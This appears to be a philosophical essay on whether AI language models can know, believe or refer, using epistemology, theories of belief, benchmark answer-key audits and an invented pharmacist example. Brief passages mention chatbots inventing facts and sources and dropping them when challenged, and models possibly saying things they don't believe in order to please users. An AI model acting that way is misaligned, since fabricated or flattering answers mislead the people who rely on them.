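# Can an AI System Know Something? Truth, Belief, Reliability and Safety as Conditions on Knowledge

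## What knowledge requires and how the question arises for machines

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, and most of it concerns knowledge that something is so, such as that Paris is in France or that smoking causes cancer. The words after "that" express a proposition, which is what a statement says and is either true or false. Knowing how to do something, such as swim, is different, and so is knowing a person or a taste from direct experience. The difference matters for machines because people often credit a program with know-how based on its performance alone. A chess program that beats every human player knows how to play chess, at least in a loose sense, but this doesn't settle whether it knows any facts.

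Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, make that further question hard to avoid because much of their output consists of statements. Researchers routinely write that a model "knows" a fact. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), computer scientists and philosophers at the University of Copenhagen, compared this usage with the standard definitions in epistemology and found inconsistencies and gaps. They asked, for instance, whether GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, truly knows that the Earth is round.

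### From justified true belief to reliability and safety

On the traditional analysis, a subject S knows a proposition p if and only if p is true, S believes p, and S is justified in believing p. Nobody can know that Churchill won the American election of 1996, however sincerely they believe it, because he did not. Justification means having good reasons or evidence, and requiring it excludes lucky guesses. A gambler who correctly guesses that a horse will win does not know that it will, even if he feels certain.

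In 1963 the American philosopher Edmund Gettier published cases in which all three parts are present and knowledge still seems to be missing. In a later example from Roderick Chisholm, a woman looks into a field, sees a shaggy dog that looks exactly like a sheep, and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. Her belief is true, but only because a real sheep is hidden behind a hill. She has the same sort of evidence that people ordinarily have about sheep. Most philosophers still deny that she knows, because the animal she saw has nothing to do with the animal that makes her belief true. Cases like this, in which a justified belief is true only by luck, are called Gettier cases.

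Many philosophers concluded that good reasons were the wrong condition for knowledge, or that they were not enough. Some replaced justification with reliability, which requires that the belief come from a process that mostly yields true beliefs, whether or not the believer can cite reasons. This view was also appealing apart from Gettier, because dogs and toddlers seem to know where the food is but cannot give an argument for it.

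Requiring reliability does not rule out the sheep case. Looking into a field in daylight is a reliable way to find out about sheep, but the woman was still lucky to be right. Other philosophers therefore add a condition on the individual belief, called safety, which requires that a belief formed in that way could not easily have been false. Safety in this sense is unrelated to preventing harm by AI. The woman's belief is not safe, because the real sheep could easily have wandered off through a gap in the hedge that morning, and she would still have looked at the dog and formed the same belief.

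Put together, this gives four conditions on knowing a proposition:

- Truth: the proposition is so.
- Belief: the subject takes it to be so.
- Reliability: the process behind the belief yields mostly true beliefs in the conditions where it operates.
- Safety: a belief formed in the same way could not easily have been false.

Not every epistemologist accepts all four conditions, and some hold that knowledge cannot be broken down into parts. For machines, the move away from justification also has a practical reason. A tester can count a program's right and wrong answers, but there is no agreed way to tell whether a program has reasons.

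The last condition depends on what "easily" means. Suppose that a cyclist rides through a red light without looking and comes out unhurt, but a lorry crossed the junction three seconds earlier. With a slightly quicker start from the previous lights, the cyclist would have hit it. The collision is a close case (philosophers say "nearby possible world"), which is a situation that could easily have come about instead of the actual one. A collision with a crashing aeroplane at the same junction is also possible, but it would have taken a long chain of changes, and nobody would call the ride reckless because of it. Beliefs can be close to error in the same way. Someone who reads the time off a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago gets it right, but would have got it wrong by looking a few minutes later.

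### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is an artificial neural network, which means layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a number attached that sets its strength. These numbers are the weights. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how training sets them. The network receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token, a word or piece of a word, that might come next:

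P(token_i | token_1, token_2, …, token_{i−1})

An algorithm then adjusts the weights a little to improve the network's predictions, and repeats this over text that often runs to trillions of words. The resulting model can continue text plausibly but is bad at following instructions. A later stage, post-training, adjusts the weights again, using sample conversations and human-ranked answers, so that the model is more likely to give helpful, honest and harmless answers.

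The weights then stay fixed in ordinary use. The prompt changes from one occasion to the next and contains all the text the model has to work from: the operator's standing instructions, the conversation so far, and the user's question. The model uses the prompt to compute probabilities for the next token. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers on different draws. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens.

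Many assistants can also use tools. For example, the model writes a search query, and the software runs the search and adds the results to the prompt. The answer then depends on a web page or a database as much as on the model's weights.

### An invented example

Suppose a pharmacist asks an AI assistant whether a common drug interacts with a rarely prescribed one, and the assistant correctly answers that it does. The case and its figures are invented.

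Testers asked this assistant 10,000 drug questions, and it answered 97% of them correctly. A third of its 300 errors were on the 500 questions about rarely prescribed drugs, of which it answered only 80% correctly. It answered about 98% of the other 9,500 correctly. The testers then asked it the pharmacist's question 200 times in varied wording, and it gave the wrong answer 4 times.

The answer is true, so the first condition holds. Whether the assistant believes the answer is disputed. Its reliability depends on how the pharmacist's question is classified, since the figure is 97% for drug questions and 80% for questions about rarely prescribed drugs. Whether the answer is safe is also unclear, because 4 failures in 200 might seem negligible or might seem to prove that the assistant could easily have been wrong.

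### What would do the knowing

All of this assumes that "the assistant" names one thing. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) argues that it may not. A model, a retrieval system, a database and a tool interface can together produce what looks to the user like one speaker, and sentences about what "the AI" knows or wants don't specify what it is that does the knowing or wanting.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews several candidates from the philosophical literature for what the knower might be. One is the model, the mathematical function that the architecture and weights define. Beckmann and Butlin report three objections from the philosopher David Chalmers. A function is an abstract object that need not exist anywhere in the physical world, it does not change during a conversation, and even when computers run it, its behaviour varies too much between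 contexts to fit a single character. Hardware is no better a candidate, because successive turns of one conversation may go to servers in New York, Texas and California, while one chip handles many strangers' conversations at once.

The remaining candidate is the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin favour what they call the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, whichever machines do the computing. They also take seriously two candidates that involve the persona a model adopts. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers an entity tied to the conversation's thread of memory, which can survive a change of model partway through. He credits it with "quasi-beliefs", a deliberately guarded term.

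Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, rejects all of these proposals. He holds that only the transcript and the unchanged weights link one step of a conversation to the next, and that this link is too weak to make a lasting subject. Beckmann and Butlin answer that the model also stores the results of its earlier internal processing and uses them at each new token. In Llama 3 70B, a model of modest size, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, times 100 positions), and each link carries 128 numbers. Birch might reply that the same weights could recompute all those stored results from the transcript, so it is not obvious that they add a new kind of link.

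In the drug example, the choice of knower changes how we interpret the 200 answers. If the knower is the model, a single candidate gave the right answer 196 times and a wrong one 4 times, and we have to work out which answer it believes. If the knower is the conversation, and each trial was a new conversation, there are 200 candidates, 196 right and 4 wrong, and none of them need have contradicted itself. If the assistant looked the interaction up in a database, the model's weights may contain nothing about these two drugs.

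The error rates, however, depend on more than the weights. Raising the temperature, rewriting the standing instructions or removing the search tool may change the 97% figure without any change to the weights. Reliability and safety both concern how an answer is produced, so it makes sense to assess them for the whole system that produces it, meaning the trained model together with its instructions, tools and sampling settings. The pharmacist got an answer from the system in one conversation, and the 200 trials are evidence of how that conversation might otherwise have gone.

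Choosing this unit does not show that the system is a mind. Someone who thinks that only minds can know will want to draw the boundary around the mind, wherever that turns out to be. Beckmann and Butlin allow that there may be no single correct way to draw it, because people ask the question for many different purposes.

### What philosophers and computer scientists have said

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists to compare their preferred definitions of knowledge and their views on whether language models can know things. The two questions are related because someone who thinks knowledge requires reasons may judge a model differently from someone who thinks it requires only a reliable process.

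The answers reflect opinion in 2024 about the models of that time. Someone who answered "no" about those models could still believe that a language model could, in theory, know something. A later survey of researchers, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), is about intelligence, which differs from knowledge because a very intelligent person may not know whether two drugs interact.

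Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, argue that a language model fails the traditional analysis of knowledge. They argue that believing a proposition means taking it to be true, which is a mental state, and that machines have no mental states and therefore no beliefs or knowledge. In their view, to say otherwise is a category mistake, the error of applying a concept to the wrong kind of thing. The argument is valid, but it depends almost entirely on the premise that machines have no mental states, which the other side disputes. Its scope is also limited, because Krzanowski and Lipińska largely leave aside rivals to the traditional analysis and grant in passing that reliability accounts allow for knowledge in animals and machines.

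Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argues instead from how language models work. On this account, a language model completes patterns stochastically, and so forms no beliefs or models of the world. Formally, the process is a walk through a vast graph of transitions between pieces of language.

Millière and Buckner call one hasty way of reaching that conclusion the redescription fallacy. The fallacy is to infer that, because training rewarded a model for predicting tokens, predicting tokens is all the model does. This inference ignores post-training, which tunes the model for other things, and mistakes the goal that shaped a system for a full description of it. Natural selection favoured animals that left offspring, but it does not follow that leaving offspring is all that animals do. Perc may still be right about what goes on inside these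 models, but showing this requires a study of trained models, not just a description of how they learn.

### Whether people can learn from a system that knows nothing

Whether an AI system can know something is easily confused with whether people can know things by relying on what AI systems produce. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, is mostly concerned with the second question. One of his examples is AlphaFold 2, a model that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Checks against data show that a high fraction of its predictions are highly accurate, and Beisbart thinks it fair to say that people are justified in believing the next one. A biologist can accept this without supposing that AlphaFold 2 believes anything about proteins, much as people learn the temperature from thermometers without supposing that thermometers have beliefs.

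So the pharmacist might come to know that the two drugs interact even if the system knows nothing. The system might also know this when the pharmacist does not. Suppose the pharmacist picked the system at random from ten apps on a phone, and the other nine give poor advice about drugs in the same confident tone. The pharmacist would have believed whichever app came up, so their true belief could very easily have been false, however good the app they opened.

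The test results matter to both questions because a person who simply repeats the system's answers will have the same error rate. A pharmacist who checks each answer against a reference book can avoid the system's errors, and may know things about rarely prescribed drugs that a system that is right about them 80% of the time does not.

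## Truth: what an AI's answer says and whether it is so

"She knows that the drugs interact, but they don't" contradicts itself, because knowledge guarantees truth. Certainty and good evidence don't, so there is no contradiction in "she is certain that they interact, but they don't" or "she has excellent evidence that they interact, but they don't". People sometimes talk as if knowledge could be false. The philosopher Allan Hazlett's example is that everyone knew that stress caused ulcers, until two Australian doctors showed that bacteria do. The usual reply is that the speaker is describing how things looked at the time. If asked whether doctors back then really knew the cause of ulcers, most people would say that the doctors only thought they did.

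An AI system, like a person, can know only what is true. The drug assistant gave wrong answers in 4 of the 200 trials, and those answers were not knowledge, however good its record on other questions. The four errors do not make the other 196 answers less true.

An answer can also be neither true nor false if it is too vague. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) describes a mild case from a test of short factual answers. The question was how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department, and the answer key gave 7. A model replied that the series never states the number but that it was clearly a long time. On replies like this, the automatic grader was inconsistent across repeated runs about whether the model had attempted an answer. Similarly, an assistant that says two drugs "may interact in some patients" makes a claim that is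 true of many pairs of drugs and gives a pharmacist very little information.

### Whether a model's words refer to anything

A more radical doubt is whether a language model's output means anything. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two instances of the same sentence. Ants walking through sand happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same words in a text message. Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved it, but the ants have said nothing and so have made no mistake. The dispute is about whether a model's output is like the ants' trail or like Luke's message. That depends largely on whether its words refer, that is, stand for particular things in the world.

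Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a model cannot learn meaning from text alone. They distinguish form, the observable marks or sounds of language, from meaning, which they define as a set of pairs, each matching an expression with something a speaker can intend to communicate with it. To understand an expression is to work out that intention. What speakers intend to communicate is about things outside language, such as windows and bank accounts. A model that learns only by predicting text receives the expressions but never the intentions, so Bender and Koller conclude that it has nothing from which to learn how the two are paired.

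In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, an octopus taps the telegraph cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns to predict one islander's replies, then cuts the cable and takes his place. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander is running from a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with sticks. Bender and Koller put the bear emergency to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Current assistants give sensible advice about bears. This weakens the prediction that such systems will fail the test, although many current systems have also learned from images and human feedback. Sensible advice does not refute the claim about meaning, since Bender and Koller also hold that readers supply much of the sense in a fluent reply.

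The main reply draws on externalism about reference, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s. On this view, what a word refers to depends much more on its history in a community of speakers than on what the individual speaker knows. Luke's only substantive belief about Peano is false and fits Gödel better, but when Luke uses the name "Peano" he still refers to Peano, because he got the name from people whose use of it traces back to him. In the same way, someone who can't tell elms from beeches says something false when they point at an elm and call it a beech.

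Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's training text is therefore more than bare form, because its words come with histories of this kind. The model got the name of the pharmacist's rarely prescribed drug from articles and labels, whose writers were using a name that goes back to whoever coined it. In their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever had already argued on externalist grounds that an AI system's words can refer, but they thought the standard externalist theories were too closely tailored to humans to cover machines. Mandelkern and Linzen think those theories may work as they are if a model counts as part of the community of speakers, and they leave open whether it does.

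Kripke also required that people who pick up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from, and a language model may have no such intention. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that externalism shows speakers can refer to something while knowing nothing about its nature, but not that they can refer without intending to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the required intention must be very slight, since small children manage to refer to things. Millière and Buckner describe two bolder replies. Koch argues that a model's design can replace the intention, because a system built to reproduce patterns of use will keep its own use in line with earlier use. Pepp argues that mechanical repetition is enough to pass reference on.

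Pepp's view is plausible, at least about whether a sentence is true. Suppose a printer accidentally drops the word "not" from a leaflet, which now says that two drugs may be taken together. The leaflet is wrong even though nobody intended to say that. If a model's words inherit their meaning in this way, the assistant's answer can be true even if Bender and Koller are right that the assistant has not learned what it means. Whether the assistant believes the answer is a separate question.

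A model's words can inherit their meaning only if they have a history of use, and models also produce new words. For example, an assistant might invent a drug name and warn of an interaction with that drug. Philosophers disagree about whether such a warning is false or expresses nothing that could be true or false. On either view the warning is not true, so nobody can know it.

Established words can cause problems too. Mandelkern and Linzen grant that a model's training text comes from many communities, so some of the model's words may not have a determinate reference. Suppose one brand name belongs to different drugs in two countries. An answer that uses the name could be true of one drug and false of the other, and only the context, such as where the pharmacist works, would settle which drug the answer is about.

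### Answers that go out of date

"China is the most populous country" was true for a long time but is now false, because India has overtaken China. The sentence is about the time when someone uses it, so the same words make a different claim in different years. A model that learned the sentence when it was true and repeats it today gives a false answer, even though its weights have not changed.

Medical answers go out of date in different ways. If two drugs interact, a model's answer that they don't was false even before anyone noticed the interaction. But the answer "There is no known interaction between these drugs" may have been true until someone published the first report.

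Answer keys also go out of date. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined five widely used factual benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with an answer key. They picked out the questions whose answers change over time and compared the keys with current answers from the web. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of these questions had outdated keys, depending on the benchmark. One key still listed China as the most populous country. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, was marked wrong for giving the current answer on 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions. The figures are rough because a manual check found that about one in ten of the retrieved answers did not match the evidence.

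Giving a model a passage to read does not help if the passage is out of date. One of the five benchmarks supplies a passage with each question. Without the passages, the small model Qwen2.5-7B agreed with current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than with the old answer key, but with them it agreed with the old key 12.2 points more often than with current facts.

### Answers that are only approximately true

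AlphaFold 2 predicts the positions of a protein's atoms. If these predictions are read as exact, nearly all of them are false, because the positions are slightly off. Beisbart allows for this, and expects the next prediction to be true "or at least an excellent approximation". But a false prediction cannot be known, even if it is an excellent approximation.

Someone could know the weaker proposition that the atoms lie within a certain distance of their predicted positions. That proposition is either true or false, but somebody has to choose the distance. A margin wide enough to make the proposition true may be too wide for a chemist designing a drug to fit the protein.

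Haas and colleagues had to choose margins of error for numerical answers in their benchmark. Their key gives the longitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, as 33.7738 degrees and accepts anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022. When they rewrote the numerical answers as ranges, the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions. Another question was how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913. The key gave 200, and a model answered 180, which is right with a margin of 10% but not with one of 5%. The choice of margin depends on how precisely to take the claim that she classified 200 stars an hour, which astronomy can't settle.

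### Questions with no agreed answer

People sometimes give different answers because they are answering different questions. One physics benchmark included a question about the lowest energy of a model of interacting spins but didn't specify a convention, and two possible conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four. Each answer is true under its convention. "Do these drugs interact?" can be ambiguous in the same way if one reference work lists every measurable effect and another lists only those that harm patients.

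Experts may disagree even when a question is clear, such as whether one drug raises the level of another in the blood. That question presumably has a true answer that nobody has yet established, and a system that gives it meets the truth condition even though no tester can confirm it. But the question of which of two treatments is better may have no single true answer, if it depends on how a patient weighs a longer life against side effects.

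Benchmarks contain many questions that are hard to classify. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test across many subjects. They approved 668 unchanged and revised 1,143, sometimes correcting only the worked explanation. They labelled the remaining 689 uncertain. The reasons included disagreement between experts and a lack of reviewers with the right expertise, so an uncertain question may still have a good answer.

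### Agreement with an answer key

In the invented example, it is simply part of the story that the assistant answered 97% of the questions correctly. Real testers compare answers with a key and count the matches. *DeepFact* (2026) writes the usual score for a model that checks facts as

Score = (1/N) Σ 1[ŷ_i = y_i^h]

Here N is the number of questions, ŷ_i is the model's answer to question i, and y_i^h is the human experts' answer. The bracket counts as 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. The true answer does not appear in the formula, and experts make mistakes.

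Suppose the assistant matched the testers' key on 9,700 of the 10,000 drug questions, and 2% of the key, or 200 answers, is wrong. At worst, all 200 wrong answers are among the matches, so the assistant is right on only 9,500 questions, or 95%. At best, all 200 are among the 300 mismatches and the assistant gave the true answer each time, so it is right on 9,900 questions, or 99%. A measured accuracy of 97% is therefore compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 95% to 99%.

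The true figure will be close to 99% if the assistant rarely makes the same mistakes as the key, but closer to 95% if the key and the training text both rely on, say, the same faulty reference book. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) found that mistakes do spread in this way, with errors passing unchanged from older benchmarks into newer ones. Land and Bikel detected likely errors by looking for questions on which stronger models were less likely to match the key. One model, built to score other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the wrong keys they detected, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have trained on overlapping data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks.

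An answer key with a small overall error rate can also have a large error rate on one topic. If half of the key's 200 wrong answers concern rarely prescribed drugs, which reference works may cover poorly, then the key is wrong on 100 of those 500 questions. The testers measured 80% accuracy on these questions, but the true accuracy could be anywhere from 60% to 100%.

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, used a language model to audit the keys of 612 questions from medical benchmarks. After a second review, 125 questions still had a problem:

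| Problem | Questions |
|---|---|
| Wrong key | 22 |
| Outdated key | 3 |
| Another answer equally defensible | 37 |
| Ambiguous question | 63 |

The 612 questions were not a random sample, so these numbers do not give an error rate for the benchmarks as a whole. Of the 22 wrong keys, 18 belonged to the 107 questions that all twelve of the study's main models had missed. The audit found no problems in 60 questions that all twelve had answered in line with the key, but the auditor was also a language model and could share their mistakes.

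In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists checked 308 reported errors across six benchmarks. They attributed 194 to a wrong answer key or a defective question, 95 to the grading and only 19 to the model. One grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. After the corrections, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47% to 79%, although the higher figure covers only the 116 of 202 questions that the physicists kept.

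On four of the six benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions on which the grader had rejected all of the model's attempts. This can uncover true answers that the grader rejected. Finding false answers that it accepted would also require checking the answers that match the key against evidence from a different source. For a question about two drugs, that evidence could be measurements of their levels in patients' blood.

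## Belief: what would make a machine's state a belief

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagined a creationist schoolteacher whose job is to teach evolution and who does it well. Duncan Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, discusses the teacher as someone who passes on accurate information she does not believe. She cannot know that humans evolved, because she thinks they didn't. An AI assistant's answer about two drugs might also be true without the assistant believing it.

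The easiest way to argue that models have beliefs, according to *Are language models rational?* (2024), is to start from knowledge. Models can name the capital of France, so they know what it is, and whatever knows something also believes it. This report can't rely on that argument, because whether models know anything is the question here. A better argument has to start from what belief is, and philosophers disagree about that.

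### An internal state that guides behaviour

Representationalists hold that believing something means having an internal state that represents it and plays the right part in producing what one says and does. On this view, a pharmacist who believes that two drugs interact has a brain state that represents the interaction and, together with her wish to protect patients, leads her to call the doctor.

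Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine the case for belief in language models in two steps, and the first is about representation. They take five conditions from competing theories of how an internal state comes to be about something:

- The state carries information about the thing it represents.
- It affects what the system does.
- It takes part in reasoning that resembles ordinary human reasoning.
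- Its relations to other states mirror relations in the world, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground.
- A process of selection, such as evolution, gave it the job of carrying this information.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five conditions. Much of their evidence comes from experiments that read or alter a model's internal states. For the last condition, they argue that training is also a selection process, because it favours weights that reduce errors.

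But a representation need not be a belief. Someone who imagines a sheep in an empty field represents a sheep there without believing that one is there. *Are language models rational?* suggests that beliefs differ from other representations in their standard of correctness. A belief is correct if it is true, whereas a prediction of what someone will write is correct if they write it. A model could therefore carry a lot of information about what medical texts say about two drugs without having any state whose correctness depends on the facts about the drugs.

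Predicting text differs from tracking the world where most texts are wrong. A model that only predicted old medical textbooks, for example, would do best to name stress as the cause of ulcers. Post-training can change this by rewarding accurate answers. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Mollo and Millière that such rewards give some internal states the function of tracking the world. If this argument is right, there is a stronger case that a finished assistant has beliefs than that the original text predictor did.

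### A pattern of dispositions

Other philosophers think a believer's inner workings matter only for what they dispose the believer to do. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert's brain makes her sociable, but being an extravert just means being disposed to act, think and feel in certain ways, so an alien with a very different brain could be one too. Similarly, believing that two drugs interact means being disposed to say so if asked, to avoid giving them together, to conclude that a patient taking both needs monitoring, and to feel surprised by a report that the combination is harmless.

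Surprise is a conscious experience, so in Schwitzgebel's view a system without any conscious experiences is at best a borderline believer. He expects people to disagree for a long time about whether AI systems are conscious, and meanwhile to want to talk about what robots and chatbots are likely to say and do. For this he proposes belief*, which keeps the dispositions to behave and to draw inferences but drops the dispositions to have conscious experiences.

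Roughly, a language model has the belief* that two drugs interact if it consistently answers that they do when asked, and often mentions the interaction when it is relevant to something else the model is writing. It must rarely deny the interaction or claim not to know about it, and must commonly draw the obvious conclusions where they matter. This pattern must be fairly stable unless the model receives contrary evidence.

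In the invented example, the assistant gave the right answer in 196 of 200 trials, so it does well on consistency. But every trial was a direct question. If the pharmacist didn't mention interactions and just asked for a weekly schedule for a patient who takes both drugs, an assistant with the belief* would usually include a warning. If the pharmacist replied "I don't think that's right" without giving a reason, an assistant that promptly agreed would lack the stability that belief* requires.

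Schwitzgebel judged that the models of early 2025 mostly fell short of having beliefs*. When he asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron and then, a few lines later, cobalt. But he thought the models probably did have the belief* that Paris is the capital of France. Current models are far more capable, but they too could have beliefs* about common drugs and none about rare ones.

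Whether belief* is enough for knowledge depends on whether belief requires consciousness. Schwitzgebel points out that people care what others inwardly think, and that someone who says one thing while inwardly thinking the opposite does not clearly believe what they say. But this shows only that contrary experiences count against belief, and a system with no experiences has no contrary ones. Schwitzgebel grants that intuitions about such a system probably diverge. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), belief does not require consciousness on most theories of belief. Psychologists also speak of unconscious attitudes, although the people who have them are conscious.

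### The best explanation of behaviour

Interpretationists, such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that to have beliefs is to behave in ways that beliefs best explain. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, cite Goldstein and Lederman's definition, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. An interpreter must therefore attribute beliefs and desires together. Someone who says that two drugs interact may believe it and want to protect the patient, or may disbelieve it and want to sell a different drug, and only the rest of their behaviour can show which.

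Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*, find evidence for beliefs and intentions in models' use of new names. For example, a model can draw a picture with typed characters and name one of its parts. The name's reference cannot come from the training text, because nobody had used the name for that part before. An intention to name the part would explain how the name refers to it.

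A common objection to interpretationism is that it makes belief too easy to have. *AI Wellbeing* notes that some versions might imply that thermometers have beliefs, while others avoid this by adding background conditions.

Goldstein and Levinstein next ask whether models have robust dispositions to act, which representationalists also usually require for belief. They think the evidence is weaker here. They cite coding agents, language models that can edit files and run programs, as evidence in favour. These agents break a goal into parts, test their work and change a plan that fails. But their goals come from the user, and each session starts without memory of the last. A small change in a prompt can also change a model's behaviour a great deal, and Goldstein and Levinstein call this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs.

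Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two ways a model that gives inconsistent answers could still have beliefs. One is that each conversation is a separate agent with its own beliefs. The other is that the model has stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it does not believe. But if inconsistent answers count as lies, it is hard to say what behaviour would be evidence against belief. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open and ask for more research on how stable models are across prompts.

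Smolin and Wilder's experiment bears directly on this. They chose 500 cases in each of three areas, one of which was screening patients for kidney disease, and made 16 different requests about each case. Some asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision or offered a bet. Smolin and Wilder assumed that one number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision they used

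logit Pr(a_j = 1 | z) = α_j + β_j · logit(z)

Here a_j is the answer to request j, with 1 for yes, and logit(x) is log(x/(1 − x)). The constants α_j and β_j set how high z must be before the model usually says yes and how sharply its answers switch from no to yes. Smolin and Wilder estimated these constants from other cases, then inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate.

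This weakens the objection from instability, at least for capable models judging a case described in the prompt. A model might be less consistent about a fact it has to recall, such as a rare drug interaction. Smolin and Wilder also acknowledge that the result doesn't show that interpretationism is true. Someone who accepts the predictions but doubts the theory can say that the models have Chalmers's quasi-beliefs. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) emphasises that these may or may not be genuine beliefs.

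### Imitation without understanding

In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Henry Shevlin (2026) groups views about AI minds into three kinds. On the "mindless machines" view, saying that a language model believes something is both false and inappropriate. On the "mere roleplayers" view, saying so is false but useful, like talking about what a character in a novel believes. On the "minimal cognitive agents" view, which Shevlin finds promising, models may have beliefs and desires to a limited degree, but perhaps few other mental states.

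Many defenders of the mindless view say that a language model is just an algorithm for predicting text. Shevlin replies that an account of a system's algorithm does not rule out a psychological account of it. For example, scientists can explain how people sense temperature by describing nerve cells, and it is still true that people feel cold.

Pritchard argues that generative AI does not understand the language it produces, because it has learned from vast amounts of human writing to mimic human thought and reasoning, and mimicking thought well is different from thinking. Without that understanding, it cannot believe that what it says is true. In this respect he thinks it is more like a thermometer than a liar, because liars have beliefs about what they say.

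The step from not understanding to not believing is plausible, since someone who recites a Finnish sentence by sound alone does not thereby believe what it says. The step from imitation to lack of understanding is weak. A child who learns to count by imitating her parents can count, although an actor who imitates a drunk isn't drunk. Whether belief is more like counting or drunkenness depends on which theory of belief is right. If belief is a pattern of dispositions to speak and act, a complete enough imitation of a believer is a believer. Pritchard's argument largely assumes that belief is absent. He needs a theory on which belief requires something that imitation leaves out, but he does not argue for one. He mostly cites other authors for the claim that models lack understanding, and he acknowledges some dissent.

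Pritchard also notes that chatbots sometimes invent facts and sources, and usually retract them as soon as a user objects. He uses this mainly to argue that AI answers are unsafe, but it is also a good reason to doubt that the chatbot believed those claims. It does not show that a chatbot can't believe anything, and this reason for doubt would not apply to a system that stood by its answer about the two drugs.

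Arguments that models have beliefs can also assume what they need to show. Millière and Buckner describe one by Cappelen and Dever, who start from the fact that people reliably and literally say that models answer questions. Cappelen and Dever hold that answering a question makes sense only as the act of something with beliefs and intentions, and they conclude that models have both. Pritchard could reply that models only seem to answer.

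*From cacophony to hierarchy* makes a more careful argument from imitation, about consciousness. When an animal shows signs of pain, nobody supposes that it got them by imitating creatures in pain, but a language model did get its humanlike behaviour by imitating humans, so its behaviour is weaker evidence of consciousness. This argument has less force against belief. Imitation is enough to explain why a chatbot says it feels happy, but to answer new questions about drugs correctly, a system needs information about drugs, however it learned to talk. Similarly, Goldstein and Levinstein say that representing the world may be an efficient way to predict text.

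### Playing a part

A language model can write as a pharmacist in one conversation and as a quack in the next. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue that a chatbot has no voice of its own behind the roles it plays. They call this "role-play all the way down" and conclude that it makes little sense to speak literally of a chatbot's beliefs.

Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to illustrate why they think a chatbot has no settled character. A chatbot that agrees to think of an object does not normally settle on one. It makes up each answer to fit the previous ones, and if the player asks it to generate its final answer again, it may name a different object that fits just as well. They add that a chatbot could avoid this problem in the game by writing an object in a hidden note.

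The comparison with twenty questions works less well for facts about the world. No fact outside the game determines which object the chatbot had in mind, but whether two drugs interact does not depend on what anyone says. An actor with a script can play a pharmacist without knowing any pharmacology, but an improviser who correctly answers 9,700 of 10,000 drug questions in character must be getting information about drugs from somewhere. A system that answers this well therefore has that information even if it is playing a role. It might still not believe that the two drugs interact, if it would deny the interaction just as readily in another role.

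Shevlin objects that role-play normally requires someone to do it. An improvising actor's character sounds angry because the actor intends to portray anger. If there is no actor with beliefs and intentions, something else has to explain why talk of beliefs predicts a chatbot's behaviour so well. Patterns in the training text may explain the behaviour of a raw text predictor, which drifts between voices. Shevlin thinks they explain finished assistants poorly, because these keep a stable character while they search the web and take in new information. Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about models before post-training, so their argument may not carry over to such assistants.

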